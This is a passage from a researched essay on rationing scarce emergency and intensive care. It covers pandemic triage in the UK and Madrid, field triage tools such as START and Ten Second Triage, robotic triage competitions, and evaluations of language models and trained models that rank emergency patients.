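There were also reports of staff imposing "do not resuscitate" notices on whole groups, such as older people or people with learning disabilities. Government health departments had discouraged this, but Hallett remarked that the message didn't seem to have reached everyone. Blanket notices have the same fault as the order of evacuation at Memorial, because a document about one treatment is used to rank people. In the UK, patients hadn't necessarily agreed to the notices. Several witnesses told the inquiry that a patient or family had learned of a notice only after the patient had died or gone home,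 according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

### Diluted care and the deaths it causes

Hospitals can also ration by giving each patient less. A British intensive care nurse normally looks after one patient. From the end of March 2020, one nurse could be responsible for up to four, according to the inquiry, and Summers and Suntharalingam put the early maximum at six. One nurse told the inquiry that there was time only to deal with the alarms. Some English hospitals came so close to running out of oxygen that staff rationed it and sent patients elsewhere.

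When hospitals spread care thinly, staff don't have to choose explicitly between two patients or rank them under a protocol, which may be easier on the staff. But a nurse with too many patients may not notice that a breathing tube has slipped, and someone may die who would have lived in a less crowded unit.

The best-known estimate of deaths from hospital overload comes from the United States. In *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals* (2021), Sameer Kadri and colleagues studied 144,116 patients admitted between March and August 2020. They scored each hospital's load by the number and severity of its Covid-19 patients relative to its beds. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the odds of death in the most overloaded 1% were about twice those in the less busy half. They estimated that nearly one in four of the deaths was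 potentially attributable to overload.

This estimate is observational and may be too high. Packed hospitals tend to admit only the sickest people, and patient records don't contain enough data to adjust fully for this. The estimate also leaves out people who died at home because the hospital was full. Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) linked treatment outside the critical care unit with a lower chance of surviving to leave hospital, though differences between the patients treated inside and outside the unit could explain part of that link.

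Load balancing means moving patients, staff or equipment so that no hospital has to ration while another has room. It avoids having to decide whose life matters more. It could also save more lives than a better way of ranking patients, if overload kills even a fraction of the people that Kadri and colleagues estimated. The protocols simulated in Rochester saved at most 29 more patients per 1,000 than a lottery did.

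Northwick Park Hospital in north-west London normally had about two dozen critical care beds. At the peak of the first wave it ran at 230% of its usual capacity and sent patients to hospitals across the region, including specialist heart and lung centres and a temporary hospital in a conference centre. Volunteers staffed many of the first transfer services, which had no funding. By the second wave, the NHS was moving patients between regions and relieving many of the busiest hospitals before they became as crowded as they had been in the spring.

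Official figures could easily have hidden Northwick Park's situation. England reported occupied beds as a share of the theoretical maximum after expansion, whereas Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland reported them as a share of beds before the pandemic. On England's measure, Northwick Park would have seemed well under 100% full for most of that time. CRITCON therefore relies on frontline staff's judgement. If clinicians report severe strain and the bed count suggests otherwise, managers are supposed to believe the clinicians until someone proves them wrong. But a hospital that wants to look prepared or send its patients away can also game a subjective scale.

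Moving someone on a ventilator has risks of its own. Summers and Suntharalingam review the evidence and call it inconclusive:

- **North-west London:** among 137 patients transferred with Covid-19, lung function got worse for a short time but survival was unaffected. The journeys were short, and the researchers didn't adjust for differences between patients.
- **Scotland:** in a unit with 108 patients, those who had moved because of a lack of capacity were not significantly more likely to die. A group this small could easily hide a moderate increase in risk.
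- **Sweden:** across 11,176 transfers before the pandemic, moving a patient for lack of capacity was associated with 25% higher odds of death within 30 days. If 20% of patients would otherwise die, that means almost 24%.

The seemingly worrying Swedish result comes from a comparison with patients who were being sent back to their home hospitals, many of whom were probably recovering. The relevant comparison is with similar patients who stayed in an overcrowded unit, and none of these studies made that comparison well.

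Load balancing still leaves some allocation decisions, because somebody has to choose which patients to transfer. The hardest-hit units usually sent their most stable patients, who could best survive the journey. Staff were left with the patients most likely to die and seldom saw anyone recover. Some families refused a transfer or threatened staff, and the unit then had to move someone sicker. In those cases, who stayed depended partly on how forcefully relatives objected.

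### Should governments publish a rule in advance?

One position is that publishing an allocation rule is dangerous because people will use it too early. A doctor with a score sheet may start turning away frail patients while beds are still free, and the sheet makes this look official. People with disabilities have particular reason to worry, since NICE had to change the first version of its algorithm after only two days.

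Summers and Suntharalingam take the opposite view, arguing that early and inconsistent triage becomes more likely when nobody discusses it, because staff under pressure will improvise. If a published rule has a clear trigger, doctors know when not to ration as well as how to ration. Advocates for people with disabilities went to court in 2020 over the decision not to publish guidance, fearing that the lack of it would lead to unfair treatment that nobody could see. They lost, but their case shows that the groups most at risk from a bad rule don't necessarily prefer having no rule.

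British experience mostly supports publication. The government issued no rule, and health workers still reported early rationing, instructions not to escalate whole groups of patients, and blanket notices. Withholding the rule therefore didn't prevent the harm that opponents of publication fear. Publishing one might not have prevented it either, because a paramedic at a patient's bedside might not have opened a framework about the last intensive care bed, or found anything in it that applied.

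The Madrid case shows that a rule can do harm when officials circulate it without public debate or a stated condition for when it applies. In March 2020 the regional government sent out protocols that advised against transferring care-home residents to hospital if they had severe physical dependence or serious cognitive impairment. Alberto Reyero, the region's minister for social policy, objected at the time that this was unethical and possibly illegal. The regional government later called the protocols drafts.

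In March and April 2020, 7,291 residents of Madrid's care homes died without being taken to hospital. The protocols don't explain all of those deaths, since many of the residents would have died in hospital too, and at the worst point the hospitals were overflowing. But the criteria were based on how much help a person needed in daily life, which is a poor measure of their chance of surviving, and they were applied at the care homes, where few outsiders could see. Bereaved families have been pursuing the matter in court ever since.

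The British and Madrid governments each had a draft. A professional society with no power to impose the British draft published it, along with its reasoning and the condition that would trigger its use, while the Madrid draft reached decision-makers with official backing. A draft can therefore be both secret and used early, and the third of British health workers who had instructions from their employers may have been in a similar but milder position.

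Officials sometimes avoid discussing how to ration intensive care because they expect the public to find the subject intolerable. In the summer of 2020, researchers put hypothetical choices to 763 people, selected to represent the UK population. The respondents broadly supported saving as much life as possible when not everyone could be saved, and were willing to consider factors such as age and frailty. It is easier to accept rationing in a questionnaire than when a relative is refused a bed, but the result gives governments less reason to avoid the subject.

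In *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that the UK government and the devolved administrations publish a framework for allocating adult intensive care when it is saturated (recommendation 7). It says they should consult the public widely, explain clinicians' legal duties and define clear triggers for using the framework, based at least partly on a UK-wide measure of strain such as CRITCON. During a pandemic, officials would have to report publicly on any use of the framework and review it regularly against current patient data, which could reveal a fault like the timing of New York's reassessments.

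The inquiry asked for a plan and timeline for this work within six months, by 19 September 2026. The UK government responded to the inquiry's ten recommendations on 14 September, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026). The hardest part, agreeing who should get the last bed, would still remain after a plan and timeline were set.

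The framework the inquiry recommends would also cover only adult intensive care, and only once it is full. Other recommendations call for more capacity in ambulance services and emergency departments, which would reduce the need to ration there. But if that capacity also runs out, a paramedic deciding whether to leave someone at home would again have no published rule to follow.

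## Sorting casualties and guiding crowds at the scene, by people and machines

Paramedics do have a written rule for one kind of shortage, when a crash or a bomb injures more people than the first crew can treat. The best-known version is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised in the 1980s. A responder spends less than a minute with each casualty, attaches a coloured tag and moves on. The tag depends on four checks:

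1. **Walking:** anyone who can walk gets a green tag and goes to a waiting area.
2. **Breathing:** if a casualty isn't breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag. Someone who starts breathing gets a red one, as does anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute.
3. **Pulse:** a casualty with no pulse at the wrist gets a red tag.
4. **Commands:** a casualty who can't obey a simple instruction, such as squeezing a hand, gets a red tag. Everyone left gets a yellow one.

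START puts the sickest patients first, except those it treats as beyond saving. Patients with red tags go first, then yellow, then green, and responders leave those with black tags where they are. On an ordinary day a crew might spend half an hour trying to revive someone who has stopped breathing, but in a disaster others could bleed to death in that time.

Suppose a bomb drives a bolt into a woman's abdomen. She can't stand, so she doesn't get a green tag. She takes 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand when asked, so she gets a yellow tag and waits behind everyone with a red one. She may be bleeding heavily inside, but a responder using START will detect this only by checking her again after her pulse has faded or she has become confused.

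### START in real disasters

A triage rule can rank a casualty as less urgent than they are (undertriage), which harms that patient directly by delaying care, or as more urgent than they are (overtriage), which can swamp hospitals with people who could have waited. *Triage in major incidents* makes this distinction and adds that experts devised most triage tools from their own opinion, often with little evidence.

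In *Does START Triage Work?*, Kahn and colleagues (2009) tested the START triage system on a California train crash with 265 victims. They decided beforehand which outcomes would justify each tag colour, then compared the tags of 148 victims with their hospital records.

| Colour | Tags at the scene | Colour justified by hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 22 | 2 |
| Yellow | 68 | 26 |
| Green | 58 | 120 |

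Crews gave the right colour to only 66 of the 148 patients, overtriaging 79 and undertriaging three. The researchers had expected START to reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for every colour, but it reached both for none. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel Using START* reports that it caught every patient who needed a red tag, but there were only two, so the confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%.

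The tags were still useful. A patient from a more serious outcome group had an 81% chance of getting a more urgent colour than one from a less serious group, and red patients typically reached hospital over an hour before the others. Overtriage did limited harm here because so few people were badly hurt. With 20 dying passengers instead of two, the same 20 unnecessary red tags would have done far more harm.

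The opposite error was more common among other patients. When Bhalla and colleagues applied START to 100 injured people in 2015, 33% were undertriaged and 12% overtriaged, according to *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*. Only about 14% of those who should have been tagged red were given that tag. Findings may differ partly because researchers have no agreed standard for who needed a red tag.

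START looks better in exercises. In *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, responders sorted 83.6% of 1,090 simulated casualties correctly and gave only 3.7% too low a priority. But organisers script the injuries, so exercises mostly test whether responders apply the rule properly, while the train crash also tested whether the rule itself sorts people correctly.

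There is little good evidence on how often crews use tags in real disasters. Even in a British exercise, an ambulance team using an older triage tool neither tagged nor counted three of the 37 casualties.

Many casualties also leave before anyone can tag them. After the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, about a third of the early arrivals at St Luke's, a hospital near several of the affected stations, had walked there, and only 7% came by ambulance. After the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, police cars took 27 of the wounded to hospital, more than ambulances did.

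When people make their own way to the nearest hospital, those who can walk often arrive first, although START would rank them last. They can fill the emergency department before the first red (most urgent) patient arrives. Of 105 earthquake patients at one Taiwanese hospital, 81% went home, according to *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity Scale*.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

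A sorting rule achieves little if nobody is there to apply it. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the foyer of the Manchester Arena. Only one paramedic entered the foyer in the first 40 minutes, and firefighters didn't arrive until two hours after the explosion (IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*).

Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena inquiry, said that the injured and their rescuers could hear ambulance sirens and expected paramedics to arrive at any moment, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The ambulance service was short of resources, and HSJ's *Inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing calls for review of capacity* reports that only seven of its 319 vehicles could deploy immediately. But the service also failed to send enough paramedics into the City Room and didn't use the stretchers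 it had there. Much of the shortage inside the room was therefore avoidable, as was the shortage when one British hospital rationed intensive care while another had space.

The inquiry found that 20 of the 22 people who died had injuries they could not have survived, according to BBC News (2022). Of the other two, it concluded that John Atkinson would probably have survived with better care and that Saffie-Rose Roussos, who was eight, was highly unlikely to have survived. Faster triage could have saved at most two of those who died, though it might have spared some survivors pain and lasting injury.

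### Why Britain changed its rule

Britain has since adopted the Ten Second Triage tool, which police officers and firefighters can use as well as paramedics. Saunders thought triage would have been much more efficient if everyone in the City Room had known it. Park, Vassallo and colleagues (2026), in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, give several reasons for the change:

- **Measuring takes too long.** Someone with a severed artery or a blocked airway may die within minutes, while responders count other people's breaths.
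- **Older tools missed wounds to the torso.** After the 2015 attacks in Paris, responders tended to rank people with penetrating wounds to the torso too low, and people with external bleeding that pressure could stop too high.
- **Older tools gave up too early.** They often classed anyone who wasn't breathing as dead, even when there were enough responders to attempt resuscitation.
- **Paramedics may be unable to enter.** If an attacker could still be inside, police are likely to be the first to reach the injured.

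Responders using the new tool also start by asking who can walk, but then they look for severe bleeding and stop it. They check anyone who can talk for penetrating wounds to the torso, so the woman with the bolt in her abdomen would go straight into the top category. They open the airway of a casualty who isn't breathing and record them as "not breathing" instead of dead, so someone can reassess them later.

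Park and colleagues recruited 55 police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff for a test of Ten Second Triage on 37 simulated casualties. Eleven of the casualties needed a total of 14 urgent interventions, such as a tourniquet. Ten ambulance staff using the existing Major Incident Triage Tool took 1,500 seconds to sort everyone, or about 40 seconds per casualty. Teams using Ten Second Triage averaged 377 seconds, or about 10 seconds per casualty. Accuracy was almost the same, at 79.3% with the old tool and 80.3% with the new one.

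The most important result is how long the last of the 11 urgent casualties waited for treatment, which was 1,377 seconds with the old tool. The researchers report an average of 491 seconds with the new one, but the seven times they list range from 158 to 416 and average 294, so the improvement may be larger than reported.

The comparison favoured the new tool, though. Only one team used the old tool alone, in the first run, after 15 minutes of training. Participants had 30 minutes of training on the new tool, and some repeated the exercise, although the organisers moved the casualties each time. Two of the seven runs had 20 responders instead of ten. These advantages probably don't explain a gap of more than 15 minutes, but they make its true size uncertain. The new tool's speed also has a drawback, because unlike the old tool, it doesn't prompt responders to give rescue breaths to a child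 who isn't breathing.

### Drones and robots that sort casualties

Machines may be able to start triage before any responder arrives. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run a three-year competition for drones and ground robots that find casualties and estimate their injuries. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the final and $1.5 million in November 2026 (DARPA). *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scenario as a tornado that had just hit an open-air market. Some of the 54 casualties were in basements, collapsed buildings or cars, while others wandered about asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

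*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025), by one of the competing teams, describes a similar system. Ground robots drive to each person, and software estimates heart and breathing rates from changes in the sensor readings over time. The system is also meant to assess alertness and injuries. The team sends its assessments to DARPA for scoring, but could equally send them to first responders.

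DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) don't let a team's operators mark a casualty on an image, or confirm or reject the category the software proposes. START separates red from black by opening the airway to see whether breathing starts. The machines can't do this because the rules also forbid them to touch anyone, so a man with a blocked airway could look much like a dead one from a drone.

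Teams had to pass four tests, called gates, covering location, rapid triage, detailed assessment and vital signs. The rapid-triage gate used five categories instead of START's four colours. It divided urgent casualties by the help they needed. Severe bleeding required treatment within five minutes and airway injuries within ten. The other three categories were non-urgent and walking, non-urgent and unable to walk, and dead.

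For the location gate, the score is:

score = 100 × Σ(L − ½K) / (C × T)

DARPA divides the run into T intervals of five seconds and adds up the bracketed term for each one. L is the number of casualties found so far, K is the number of false reports so far, and C is the total number of casualties. In a 15-minute run with ten casualties, finding one after three minutes earns eight points, and finding the same person after 12 minutes earns two. A false report after three minutes loses four points.

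This formula implies a judgement about how to use medics' time. A false report loses half as many points as a correct one gains, so a team gains on average by reporting any shape with more than a one-in-three chance of being a casualty. A cap on the number of reports limits such guessing. The one-in-three threshold may suit a field with plenty of medics but be too low for one with two.

Unlike most triage practice, the rapid-triage gate penalises a team as much for calling a walking man urgent as for calling a bleeding woman non-urgent, even though only the second mistake is likely to kill someone. The final rounds partly correct this, because medics work alongside the machines and may reach a wrongly ranked casualty too late.

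DARPA says the grand prize went to the team that saved the most lives in those rounds. But treating dying casualties in time was worth only 20 points out of 100, according to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*. Machines could earn 25 points for locating casualties quickly and another 25 for classifying them quickly. Ranking casualties for evacuation was worth 15 points, as was choosing the right people for the first vehicles, which had four to 12 seats. Teams whose machines navigated by themselves for at least 60% of the run received a 15-point bonus, as much as they would get for treating three-quarters of the casualties who would otherwise die. All four teams in these rounds had already met that standard in the gates, so the bonus may not have affected who won.

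DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* reports that a team called DART had come first the year before with 728 points, ahead of RoboScout with 630. DART earned 536 of its points in a simulated attack on a C-130 transport aircraft and only 192 in a night ambush, where it finished behind three other teams. Coordinated Robotics, which had no DARPA funding, had the best night score, 279. The scores are points for correct findings minus penalties, so they don't show what share of casualties the machines assessed correctly.

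In 2026 DART finished second overall but won the prizes for location, rapid triage and detailed assessment. To win the rapid-triage prize, a team had to classify at least 60% of casualties correctly. The police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff in the Ten Second Triage exercise classified 80% correctly. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the categories and casualties differ and DART may have done much better than the minimum.

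Drones cover ground quickly but film people from a distance, which is a weakness because video methods often rely on subtle cues. Ground robots can carry better sensors close to the casualty, but debris slows them down, as *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) notes.

The software can also fail on the people who most need help. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, an engineer named Gaus says that robots will miss anything they haven't seen in their training data, such as a casualty half-buried in rubble or missing a limb. Someone who has just lost a leg is among the most urgent patients. Drones running the same software will also tend to miss the same kind of person, whereas human responders might each make different mistakes.

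### Ranking emergency calls

Before anyone reaches a scene, a dispatcher decides which caller gets the nearest ambulance. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that monitored emergency calls and flagged those that sounded like a cardiac arrest. The software flagged 5,242 of 169,049 calls, and dispatchers saw the alert in about half of these.

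Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of the confirmed cardiac arrests among the flagged calls, compared with 90.5% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the software on its own detected 85.0% of all confirmed arrests, while dispatchers working without alerts detected 77.5%. Its better detection therefore didn't clearly improve dispatchers' decisions, perhaps because only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest and dispatchers learned to discount the alerts.

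False alerts matter in dispatch because an ambulance racing to someone who has fainted isn't available for anyone else. The trial measured recognition but not who waited longer as a result, so it can't show whether the software improved the allocation of ambulances. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2021, so a newer system might do better.

### Following a robot out of a fire

The Copenhagen dispatchers may have trusted their software too little, but people escaping from a building may trust a robot too much, according to an experiment reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016). A robot guided each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, making obvious navigation errors for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them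 towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the one they had come in through.

All 26 followed the robot, which directed them with only a pair of lit-up arms. The researchers then tried more extreme failures with another 16 people. In one version, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with no visible way out, and four of them did not leave the way they had come in. In the shipwrecks, by contrast, some captains couldn't make men obey even by threatening them with weapons.

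These results come from 42 people, most of them students, in a university building. The participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't lead them into real danger. Following the robot in the main experiment was also defensible, since a back exit can be the safer one in a fire. The behaviour of the group dealing with the dark room is more worrying, but six people are too few to estimate how common it would be.

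Results also depend on how real the emergency feels. In the same group's earlier on-screen simulations, people tended to stop trusting a robot that had made a mistake. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says that evacuees tend to overtrust these robots, but that many factors remain unexplored. Physical experiments are hard to stage, so the researchers are building a virtual-reality version. That would allow larger samples, but people who feel safe in the headset may again trust the robot less than they would in smoke.

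When people follow a machine's instructions, they can stop using what they know about a building and about one another. A caretaker may know that the back door sticks, and a regular visitor may know of a second staircase. If both follow a robot, neither uses that knowledge, and the people behind them don't learn of it.

Suppose 100 people each have a 10% chance of choosing a dangerous exit, independently of one another. In a typical fire, about ten will choose wrongly, and all 100 will almost never do so. If they all follow a guidance system that is wrong in 2% of fires, the average falls to two people per fire, but each error sends all 100 to a dangerous exit.

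People copy one another and tend to leave by the door they know, so their mistakes aren't really independent and the contrast with machines is less sharp. The problem isn't unique to machines either, since the announcement in the south tower and the stay-put advice at Grenfell also reached a whole building. But at least one supervisor in the south tower persuaded people to ignore the announcement, whereas a crowd that trusts a robot as readily as those 26 volunteers did may not listen to anyone who objects.

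Some engineers would avoid the problem by not letting robots give directions. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns as reasons to build robots that only keep out of the way of people who are leaving. This removes the risk that a robot will direct a crowd into a dead end, but it also means the robot can't help a visitor who is lost in the smoke. The paper accepts that active guidance can work for disoriented people.

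## How AI systems rank patients and what they learn from past practice

Software that sorts patients has to rank them, whereas engineers can build an evacuation robot that only keeps out of people's way. In American emergency departments, the ranking is usually a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, and level 2 is for those at high risk. Nurses rank stable patients by how many resources, such as blood tests or a scan, they will probably need: level 3 for two or more, level 4 for one, and level 5 for none.

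### The training label

Developers build a triage model from past cases. For each patient, they pair what staff knew when the patient arrived, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, with a training label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict. A training program adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the labels. The developers then test the model on cases they left out of the training.

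In *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) used records of 74,170 visits to a children's emergency department in Korea. They turned the data and nurses' notes from each visit into a text, trained a small language model on these texts, and compared it with a more conventional model on 14,832 visits. In part of the training, the model attempted a case several times and a scoring formula rewarded the better attempts. Lee and colleagues designed their formula with safety in mind. Such a formula might deduct more points for ranking a child too low than too high, which would add a priority that isn't in the nurses' records.

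The choice of label largely determines which norm the model picks up.

| Training label | What the model predicts | How past practice affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's triage level | Whom nurses treated as urgent | The model copies nurses' habits and mistakes |
| Admission to intensive care | Whom doctors admitted | People turned away from a full unit look as if they didn't need it |
| Death or survival | Who died, given the care they got | People who went untreated look beyond saving |
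| Cost of care | On whom the health system spent money | People with poor access to care look healthy |

The triage levels nurses assign, which are the obvious training label for an AI system, are often wrong. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of over five million emergency visits in which nurses mistriaged about a third of the most urgent patients. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be ranked too low.

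*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate recorded triage decisions. When researchers swapped the patients' sex, the model's answers changed consistently, both in a large French dataset and in American records. According to *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), Guerra-Adames and colleagues used a similar method on more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux and found that identical cases got a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. Patterns in records don't prove that women received worse care, but a model trained on those records would reproduce the patterns either way.

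Cost can be a worse label. Young and Matthews describe an American algorithm that affected millions of patients and used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, as one would expect if hospitals had spent less on them than on equally ill patients of other races.

### Why survival records mislead

Whether patients die depends partly on how staff treated them, even though death looks like a more objective label than a nurse's opinion. For example, if a hospital has 100 frail patients and 100 fit ones, and admits far more of the fit ones to intensive care, any difference in death rates between the two groups may partly reflect those admission decisions.

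| | Frail | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with intensive care | 40% | 60% |
| Survival without it | 10% | 30% |
| Gain from intensive care | 30 points | 30 points |
| Patients admitted | 20 | 90 |
| Survivors among those admitted | 8 | 54 |
| Survivors among the rest | 8 | 3 |
| Survival in the records | 16% | 57% |

Intensive care raises both groups' chances of survival by 30 points, but a model trained only on the last row will predict that fit patients are more than three times as likely to survive. The patients' health accounts for 20 points of the 41-point gap in the records. The other 21 points arise because the hospital admitted fit patients at a rate 70 percentage points higher (0.7 × 30 = 21).

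The hospital still has to decide how to use the prediction. If it gives beds to the patients most likely to survive, fit patients go first, though by a wider margin than they should. If it wants each bed to save as many extra lives as possible, it has no reason to prefer either group, because ten beds would save three extra lives in each. The model would still rank every fit patient above every frail one. If the hospital uses the same model to treat the sickest first, frail patients get priority because their estimated chance of dying, based on the records, is 84%.

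The error can also grow when a new model is trained on the results. If the hospital follows the survival ranking until it admits every fit patient and no frail ones, its records will show 60% survival among fit patients and 10% among frail ones. A model trained on those records would predict even lower survival for frail patients than the first did, and its predictions would look accurate because the hospital had made them come true by not admitting those patients.

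To correct this, developers need to know who got a bed as well as who died. They can then estimate the gain separately for each group:

gain = P(survives, if admitted) − P(survives, if not admitted)

This gives 40 − 10 for the frail and 60 − 30 for the fit, or 30 percentage points each. Another method, inverse probability weighting, weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. The hospital admitted one frail patient in five, so each of the 20 admitted counts as five people. The eight survivors among them therefore count as 40, the number expected to survive if all 100 frail patients had been admitted.

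Both methods assume that frail patients who got a bed were otherwise like those who didn't. Doctors probably chose the ones who looked strongest, sometimes for reasons they never wrote down, so 40% may be too optimistic for the other 80. The methods also fail if the hospital gave no frail patients a bed, because nobody knows how they would have done with one. Informal rationing makes both problems worse, since it leaves little record of who was refused a bed and why.

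The best data would come from cases where chance decided who got a bed. Researchers could compare similar patients who arrived just before and just after a unit filled up, although a full hospital also gives worse care on its wards, which would exaggerate the benefit of a bed. The lottery that New York's ventilator guideline uses to break ties would provide even better data. If a hospital ever ran it and kept records of the patients who lost, it would have a randomised trial of ventilation among patients with the same priority. Even without a lottery, hospitals could record each refusal, the reason for it and how many beds were free at the time.

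### How well language models rank real patients

A large language model can assign an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level without any training on a hospital's own records. Past practice still affects how the model is evaluated, because researchers usually score it against the level that a nurse or doctor chose, so correcting a nurse's mistake would count as an error.

The usual measure of agreement is weighted kappa:

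κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O / Σ(i − j)²E

Here i is the recorded level, j is the model's level, O is the number of patients with that pair of levels, and E is the number expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the formula squares the difference between levels, confusing level 1 with level 3 counts four times as much as confusing it with level 2.

Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, compared the models' triage decisions with those of nurses for 16,107 consecutive adults who walked into a German emergency department. Agreement with the nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that took the model through triage in structured steps reached the top of that range, which is close to the reported agreement among human triage staff. Most models were overconfident. When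 the researchers repeated the test, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases, so a patient's place in the queue could depend on which run the hospital used.

Agreement was lower in Greece, where *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with doctors' decisions on 39,375 real cases. DeepSeek agreed most with the doctors (0.467), and the faster version of GPT-5 agreed least (0.176). The models generally ranked patients as more urgent than the doctors had.

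The errors are most worrying among the sickest patients. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), Heerschap, Foote and colleagues tested two tools on 10,030 cases from an American hospital. The better one, a language model with a prompt, matched the level staff had recorded in 57.5% of cases. It rated 13.1% of patients as less urgent than staff had and 29.5% as more urgent. But among patients staff had put at level 1, the most urgent, it rated 67.1% as less urgent, almost always at level 2. The other tool, which added fixed rules to the prompt, rated 29.8% of all patients and 85.1% of those at level 1 as less urgent than staff had.

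Some of this may be due to how the software was tested. A triage nurse can see that someone is grey or struggling to breathe, but Young and Matthews point out that written cases usually omit such signs. Still, a hospital that gave the software only a typed record would have the same problem.

The tool with fixed rules gave the same patient the same level in all 20 repeat runs, while the more accurate tool gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. It is unclear whether more structure helps. Structured steps produced the best result in Germany, but asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with staff in all five models that Young and Matthews tested. With that prompt, one model put 93% of patients at level 1, which would leave a hospital with almost no way to rank them.

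Choosing between two patients is closer to what an allocation rule has to do. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes drawn from 228,104 children's visits. The model picked the child with the more urgent triage level 73% of the time, against 50% by chance, and did better when the two levels were further apart.

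Real triage also happens in conversation, with facts arriving one at a time. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped nurse–patient conversations at five points and asked six models for a triage level each time. The models picked out relevant facts from the later exchanges, yet gave the correct level a lower probability as the conversation went on. This suggests that tests on finished records overstate how well models would do at a triage desk. But language models wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, so real patients might give different results.

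Newer models have since surpassed most of those in these studies, so the scores may be lower than what the best systems could achieve by the end of 2026. Grading would still be a problem with better models, because a model that agreed perfectly with nurses would also repeat their errors.

### Missed emergencies and unnecessary visits

A triage system can recognise emergencies well and still send people home if it treats an unnecessary visit as a serious mistake. This may partly explain a failure of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It rated 52% of the clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

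The figure is based on only 64 of the 960 responses, the ones that concerned clear emergencies. Each case had 16 versions, so these responses cover four underlying cases. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, also objected that the test was like an exam, because it made the system choose from four lettered answers and kept it from asking the questions it might ask in an ordinary chat.

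Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed the cases and separated what a model believes about a patient from what it recommends. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for its advice. If a missed emergency costs M and an unnecessary visit costs U, the way to keep the expected cost down is to send the patient to hospital whenever

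p > U / (U + M)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, anyone with more than a one-in-eleven chance of needing emergency care should go. The threshold rises to ten in eleven if the unnecessary visit is ten times as bad as the missed emergency. DARPA's scoring of casualty reports contained a threshold of this kind, set at one in three.

The models were good at ranking cases by how likely they were to be emergencies, with areas under the curve between 0.95 and 0.99. ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The referral threshold explains only part of the failure, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities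 should have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers couldn't test the original service because it was no longer available.

When the models were given no instructions, the ratio varied widely between them and even between settings of the same model. A hospital that installs one of them therefore adopts an allocation rule that nobody there chose. The right ratio also depends on the hospital. A crowded emergency department might send fewer doubtful cases to hospital than a quiet one, since each unnecessary visit delays someone else.

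### Tests for bias

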